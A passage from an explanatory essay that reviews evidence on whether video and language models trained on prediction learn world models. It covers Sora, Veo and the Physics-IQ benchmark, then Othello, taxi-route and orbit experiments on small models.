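Training on more videos did not reliably reduce error on unfamiliar cases, and larger models did no better than a medium-sized one. The medium-sized model's error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

When the models made mistakes, they seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" behaviour. They trained one model on fast balls moving in both directions and then showed it a slow ball moving to the right. Sometimes the ball turned round and went left. They trained another on red balls and blue squares and then gave it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the blue balls became squares and the red squares became balls. Colour influenced the models' output most, followed by size, speed and then shape.

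This is a problem for the claim that low prediction error forces a model to represent the process behind its data. The model predicted familiar videos almost perfectly without learning the general rule that a moving ball keeps moving at the same speed. Its training data fit both that rule and a narrower one, and its inductive bias favoured the narrower one.

The models could still do more than reproduce their training videos. When the gap between familiar speeds was small, they usually handled the missing speeds within it correctly. In a second set of experiments, they also learned to combine familiar things in new ways. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which fell and collided. Kang and colleagues held back ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Human judges found 67% of the largest model's videos of these new combinations physically implausible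 after it had trained on six combinations, but only 10% after it had trained on 60. The total number of training videos also rose tenfold, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data, but Kang and colleagues put more weight on the variety of combinations.

These small models were trained only on simple shapes, and Sora's training data was presumably far more varied. With enough variety, most situations users ask for would resemble something in the training data, so a model could be useful without having learned any general law. It would be least reliable in unusual cases, which are where engineers most need a simulator.

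### Filmed experiments

To test commercial models on real scenes, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 small experiments, including a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle and a kettlebell dropped on a pillow. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, gives a model the opening of a video and has it generate the next five seconds. Models that accept several frames get up to three seconds of video, while Sora and some others get only the last frame of the opening.

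Most of the score depends on whether movement happens in the right places. One measure divides the area that moves in both the real and generated videos by the area that moves in either. If movement covers 100 pixels in each video and 50 of those pixels overlap, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. Other measures cover timing, the amount of movement and differences between pixels. Two real recordings of the same experiment don't match perfectly, so Motamed and colleagues filmed each experiment twice and set the score for a second real recording at 100.

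Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5, and Sora scored lowest, at 10.0. VideoPoet works more like a language model than Sora does, in that it generates a video in sequence. It had the advantage of being given several frames, but it still scored 20.3 when given only one.

Sora's videos were nevertheless the most realistic. Motamed and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick the generated one. It chose correctly only 55.6% of the time with Sora, against 50% for guessing, and 74.8% of the time with the next most realistic model. Eight models are too few to prove that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated, but they do show that a convincing video can be physically inaccurate. In one test, a lit match went into a glass of water, and the model from the company Runway added a candle for the match to light.

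Sora's low score partly reflects another weakness, which is that it often cut to a new shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera. A cut changes the whole picture and ruins the match. Motamed and colleagues expected a version that obeyed the instruction to score much higher. They were also optimistic about prediction as a way of learning physics, because most models got some scenes right.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. The researchers corrected these problems, changed the scoring and tested six newer models. The scores ran from 25.3 to 34.8 out of 100. xAI's Grok Imagine Video scored highest, and Sora 2, OpenAI's successor to Sora, scored 26.5. The test doesn't include every leading model, and a video can lose points for showing a different but physically possible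 outcome, but none of the six models came close to reproducing the experiments.

Sora 2's results also show that a score can depend heavily on things other than physics. On the original version of the benchmark, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, compared with 10.0 for Sora. In April 2026, with the same prompts, it averaged 12.7. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but did not establish its cause. The model's grasp of physics probably did not change that much in half a year. Better prompts raised the score to 25.3, mainly by reducing unwanted camera movement.

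### Mazes and a falling apple

The best case for video models comes from Google DeepMind, which makes the video model Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether Veo could do tasks it had not been trained to do. They gave it an image and an instruction and examined 18,384 of the resulting videos. One task was to move a red circle through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once, while Veo 2, released a few months earlier, solved 14%.

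Veo 3 also produced plausible videos of things floating, burning and falling through air. Wiedemer and colleagues ran each of these tasks twelve times and judged the results themselves. They left precise measurement of physics to existing benchmarks, so their paper doesn't contradict the low Physics-IQ scores. Veo 3 did worse than chance on puzzles that required it to rotate or reflect a shape, and it failed to plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

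The maze result is good evidence that training on video can produce skills beyond making attractive clips. It is weaker evidence of an understanding of physics, because everything needed to solve a maze is visible in the first frame. To predict a collision, a model also has to infer things that aren't directly visible, such as how heavy the objects are.

Text prompts make such results harder to interpret. Veo's service uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues thought that this model, rather than Veo, had probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone. *A Mechanistic View* notes that if a generated apple falls, the video model may have inferred that it should, or may have followed a prompt that described the fall. OpenAI also used GPT to expand short prompts before passing them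 to Sora.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models capture patterns associated with physics, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether watching video can be enough, or whether a model must also act and see what its actions cause. Sutton's objection to language models raises the same question.

### From video to robots

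OpenAI stood by its claim when it released Sora 2 in September 2025. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the first Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video" and said that better simulators would be critical for training AI that understands the physical world. OpenAI conceded that Sora 2 made plenty of mistakes, but took the model as confirmation that more scaling "will bring us closer to simulating reality".

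Six months later OpenAI decided to close Sora, and the app shut on 26 April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the service used a lot of scarce computing power and that downloads of the app had fallen 45% by January. These commercial reasons are not evidence for or against the scientific claim. OpenAI said the Sora team would continue its research on world simulation to advance robotics. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Bill Peebles, who led the team, left in April.

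OpenAI soon changed its robotics plan as well. In November 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that the company had moved its robotics researchers to other teams. OpenAI was betting that general models could control robots without a specialised system. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O’Shei, 2026) cites an Nvidia test in which robots handled objects in a simulation. An agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models. O’Shei cautions that such results often don't carry over to real machines.

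*OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), published on the Chinese site Huxiu, adds that the agent relied on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and scored 66.3% when the model generated its answers directly. It also reports that OpenAI skipped a step that would have used an internal video model. For now, the company seems to expect more help with robots from its general models than from a simulator developed from Sora. It may not have given up on video, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports a plan to bring Sora back.

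## Experiments on small models whose world is fully known

A board game or a street map is small enough that experimenters can check a model's picture of it completely. They can't do this for a large language model, because nobody can list every fact about the world behind the internet's text. With a small world, experimenters can generate millions of sequences, train a model from scratch to continue them, and compare what it has learned with the truth. The experiment with videos of moving balls followed this design, but the experiments below mostly use tokens, so they bear more directly on Sutskever's claim.

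To tell a world model from rules of thumb, researchers also look inside the trained model. A probe can show that a fact, such as which disc is on a square, can be read from the model's internal activity, but the model may not use that fact to make its predictions. To test this, researchers edit the activity so that the probe gives a different result, then check whether the predictions change to match. Some papers, including *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), use the term "world model" only when both tests succeed.

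### Othello

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs caught between their own. The games consisted of random legal moves, and each token named the square where a disc went. The model was never given the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because another model had an error rate of only 0.02% even though its training data left out every game that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

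A probe classified 1.7% of the squares incorrectly from the trained model's activity, compared with about 26% from an untrained model's. When Li and colleagues edited the activity so that the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour, the model's predicted moves changed to those that would be legal on the altered board.

Their probe was itself a small neural network, so it might have partly reconstructed the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, could correctly read up to 99.6% of squares if it was trained to classify them as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. But late in the game, the model often worked out the legal moves before it had worked out the full board. Nanda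 and colleagues suggested that a simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty, so the model probably used shortcuts in addition to its internal board.

### Five positions on a line

Predicting legal moves can require less knowledge of a world than it seems to. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a world with five positions in a row. A marker starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. The only illegal moves are those off either end.

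| Position | Legal next moves | Is "left, left" legal? | Is "right, right" legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | no | yes |
| 2 | left, stay, right | no | yes |
| 3 | left, stay, right | yes | yes |
| 4 | left, stay, right | yes | no |
| 5 | left, stay | yes | no |

The moves in the training sequences are picked at random from the legal ones. At positions 2, 3 and 4, the best possible prediction is therefore the same, a probability of one third for each move. A model that can't tell these positions apart can still predict the next token as well as possible, but it may make worse predictions later in the sequence. For example, the marker is at 2 after "right" and at 3 after "right, right". Adding "left" to both sequences puts the marker at 1 in the first, where another "left" is illegal, and at 2 in the second, where it is legal.

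A recurrent network, an older design that carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, must distinguish 2 from 3 in that summary. A transformer can look back at the whole sequence at every step and work out the position again when it matters. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token prediction alone therefore doesn't push a transformer to compress the past into a compact description of the current situation.

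Vafa and colleagues tested which distinctions their models would carry over to a new task. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 100 labelled examples. Then they had it label other sequences, and repeated the procedure with 100 such datasets. A model with an inductive bias towards positions should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same position, and often different labels to sequences that end in different positions.

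The transformer scored 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer was also worse at telling apart positions with the same legal moves (0.63) than positions with different ones (0.71). The gap is modest, so the model had partly confused the three inner positions but did not treat them as identical. But all five types of network showed a gap, and the transformer's was larger in Othello (0.46 against 0.63). When Vafa's team fine-tuned models to output the Othello board, the boards often had mistakes that didn't change which moves were legal.

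These results suggest that training preserves a distinction to the extent that it improves prediction. A language model might likewise represent the distinctions that affect which words come next and fail to separate the rest. A model trained on internet text could still represent a great deal, because the text is so varied that almost any fact affects the wording of some sentence.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

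*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), an earlier paper by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, applies this reasoning to a larger world. It proves that, in a world with a finite number of situations and fixed rules, a model that identifies exactly which next tokens are legal after every possible sequence has recovered the rules. Near-perfect accuracy guarantees much less. For example, in a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random, regardless of the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of situations.

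For the main experiment, the team generated routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by moves such as "north" or "south-west". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The most robust model had 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and was trained on 91 million random walks. Its top prediction was almost always a legal turn, and 99% of its routes in one test were valid.

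The researchers then tried to draw the map that the model's routes implied, and had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they used correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. Another test used pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination ahead, so the same continuations should have been possible for both. In half of the cases, the model failed to treat the two routes alike. When the researchers forced detours by replacing 75% of the model's moves with the legal move it considered least likely, only 51% of its routes remained valid. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

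In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (September 2026) examined the internal activity of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from this activity at least 90% of the time.

They also showed that the model used this information. Suppose a taxi is one move south of its destination and should go north. The researchers edited the model's activity to represent the taxi as one move east of the destination, and checked whether the model now chose west. Such edits worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections the researchers could test, and in more than half of the trials for 94.0% of them. In a smaller set of 200 trials, the model made the predicted move 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections.

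The evidence for streets is somewhat weaker. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection into the model's activity and then gave the model a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets. Probes that predicted where each legal move would lead were right 89.2% of the time at intersections they had not been trained on. The model therefore had most of the street map and a separate signal for the direction of the destination. Removing the direction signal left almost all moves legal but reduced the share of taxis that reached their destination on the longest trips from 94% to 23%.

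### How the model loses its place

The model represents its situation at each step as a list of 1,600 numbers, and each intersection corresponds to a direction in that 1,600-dimensional space. There are too many intersections for all the directions to be at right angles, so some of them overlap, which researchers call superposition. The model packs the directions more tightly than it has to, with about 244 dimensions holding 90% of the variation.

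Because of the overlap, a signal for one intersection also partly activates others. On average, an intersection's closest neighbour in this space receives about two thirds of its signal. In an example with invented numbers, the true intersection has a signal of 300 and its neighbour has 200. If noise favours the neighbour by more than 100, the neighbour's signal becomes stronger and the model predicts moves for the wrong intersection. If the true signal drops to 150, the neighbour's drops to 100, and noise only has to exceed 50 to cause the same error.

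The true signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of all situations in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the map-drawing test, where they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. The model had learned the city's layout but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position, mostly in situations that were rare in its training data.

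Many of these errors did no harm, because the model tended to store intersections with the same legal moves close together. If it mistakes one such intersection for another, it can still choose a legal move, and information about the taxi's recent positions then helps it recover. The same grouping appeared on the five-position line. Early in training, the model represented which moves were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. Later it separated them while keeping much of the grouping. Here the grouping coexisted with a world model and made it more robust, although Vafa's group had treated such grouping as a sign that a world model was missing.

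When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The improvement supports their explanation. But an accurate map is little help to someone who needs directions if the system can't reliably find its place on it, and more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

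The taxi model that Vafa's group trained only on shortest routes predicted such routes very well but, unlike some other taxi models, learned little of the city's map. It found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. Yet Beckmann's team could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections inside the model, and their probes recovered only 23.5% of its streets. When detours were forced on 10% of the model's moves in the earlier study, only 6% of its routes stayed valid. The model may have learned so little because shortest routes show each street in fewer combinations than random walks do.

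The amount and kind of training also matter. Teoh and colleagues found that performance had not leveled off after one pass through the random-walk data, which is all Vafa's models had received. After six passes, an ordinary next-token model treated matching routes alike 65% of the time, and 85% of its routes survived frequent random detours, compared with 50% and 74% for the earlier model. Teoh's team also trained a model to predict both the next token and its own next internal state, which favored a compact record of its situation. That model scored 71% and 95%. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a better map than the original experiment suggested, but other training objectives may work better.

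### Orbits and gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to falling objects and much else. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would make the same advance. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens from simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

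They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The team used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched the model's answers. It returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), leaves out distance altogether. The same program found Newton's law in all five samples when it worked from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

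The experiment shows that the model's excellent predictions of position did not carry over to force. The training task may not have required force, because the simulation ignored the pull between planets and each planet followed a fixed ellipse. A model that had learned only Kepler's geometry could have predicted every position. The five formulas don't mean that the model contained five theories of gravity, since a program that fits formulas to bad predictions will produce odd formulas.

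Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa's team had turned coordinates into tokens. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the model had no information about which intervals were neighbours. Even after training, a straight-line fit between the model's representations of the tokens and their true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that represents positions so roughly can hardly work out the squared distance, r², although Liu's team acknowledged that it might store a better map in a form their test missed.

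They therefore gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as a model used its own predictions to make further ones, and the predicted planets flew off into space or fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the models to cope with such errors. But a model that saw 100 past positions still learned Kepler's solution. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

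When Liu and colleagues let a model see only the last two positions, the result reversed. The R² for force rose to about 0.999, and for the ellipse it fell to about 0.9. Two points are too few to pin down an ellipse directly, but they are enough for an approximate version of Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. To calculate that bend, the model needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

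The result fits poorly with the claim that better prediction leads to deeper understanding, because the model with the longer memory predicted better but had learned Kepler's ellipses. Newton's law appeared only when the researchers removed an easier way to predict. The sun also had the same mass in every system. If its mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough to work out how strongly it pulled. The researchers showed that the force could be read from the model, but they did not edit the model's representation of it to see whether the predictions changed.

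Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, question the original test, arguing that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the model discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This fits the earlier results, in which three of the five wrong formulas contain only a mass. A linear probe on the model without fine-tuning recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance, even for systems unlike the training data.

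So the bad formulas don't prove that the model had no information about force. Vafa's test still matters to anyone who wants to adapt a model to a new problem, because that usually involves fine-tuning. If the model loses its physics during fine-tuning, that physics won't be much help with the new problem.

### From small models to large ones

The Othello and taxi models show that next-token prediction can produce a faithful internal map that guides a model's behaviour, and the shortest-route model shows that very good prediction doesn't guarantee one. We can't tell from these results how often large language models form such maps. The small worlds had fixed rules and a limited number of situations, which the training data covered densely. Internet text covers the world unevenly and contains many errors, but it also includes explanations, such as textbook statements of Newton's law. The orbit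 model could only have inferred that law from positions.

Having the law of gravitation in its training data may not be enough for a model to apply it. In a small test, Vafa's team gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets in five solar systems and ten values of the force in each. The models had to fill in the remaining values, and most of their answers were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the test partly measured whether the models could recognise the problem. Models have also improved a lot since then.

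Researchers can approximate the small-model experiments in larger models by describing an invented world in a prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave the models a long list of words produced by a random walk across it. As the list grew, the models' internal representations of words on neighbouring squares became more alike, until they reflected the shape of the grid.

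The models could reliably continue the walk. But they struggled when the walk was in a user's message and they had to name a valid next word in their reply, even though they represented the grid just as well. They also did badly when they had to infer a rule, such as "go two squares down", from a few examples and apply it to another word. The best results were about 40% on a four-by-four grid. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so difficulty in learning the rule can't explain the whole failure. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if it is present but doesn't affect the answer. The leading reasoning models they tested were only partly successful at the task.

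The taxi model had a similar gap between its map and its behaviour, though it normally used its map well. In large models, the gap may depend partly on the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* found that worked examples can get models to use the world representations they form in context.

Ordinary stories may suit language models better than artificial grids. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even models with fewer than a billion parameters can outperform people at keeping track of things in natural narratives. But a model can succeed at this task without updating a picture of the scene as it reads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave models with up to 70 billion parameters descriptions of objects moving between boxes,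 and tested whether they update the contents of every box as they read or gather the relevant facts only when a question names a box. The paper describes their tracking as "non-incremental", which matches the second possibility. A transformer can work this way because the earlier text is still available to it, just as it can go back over the moves on the five-position line.
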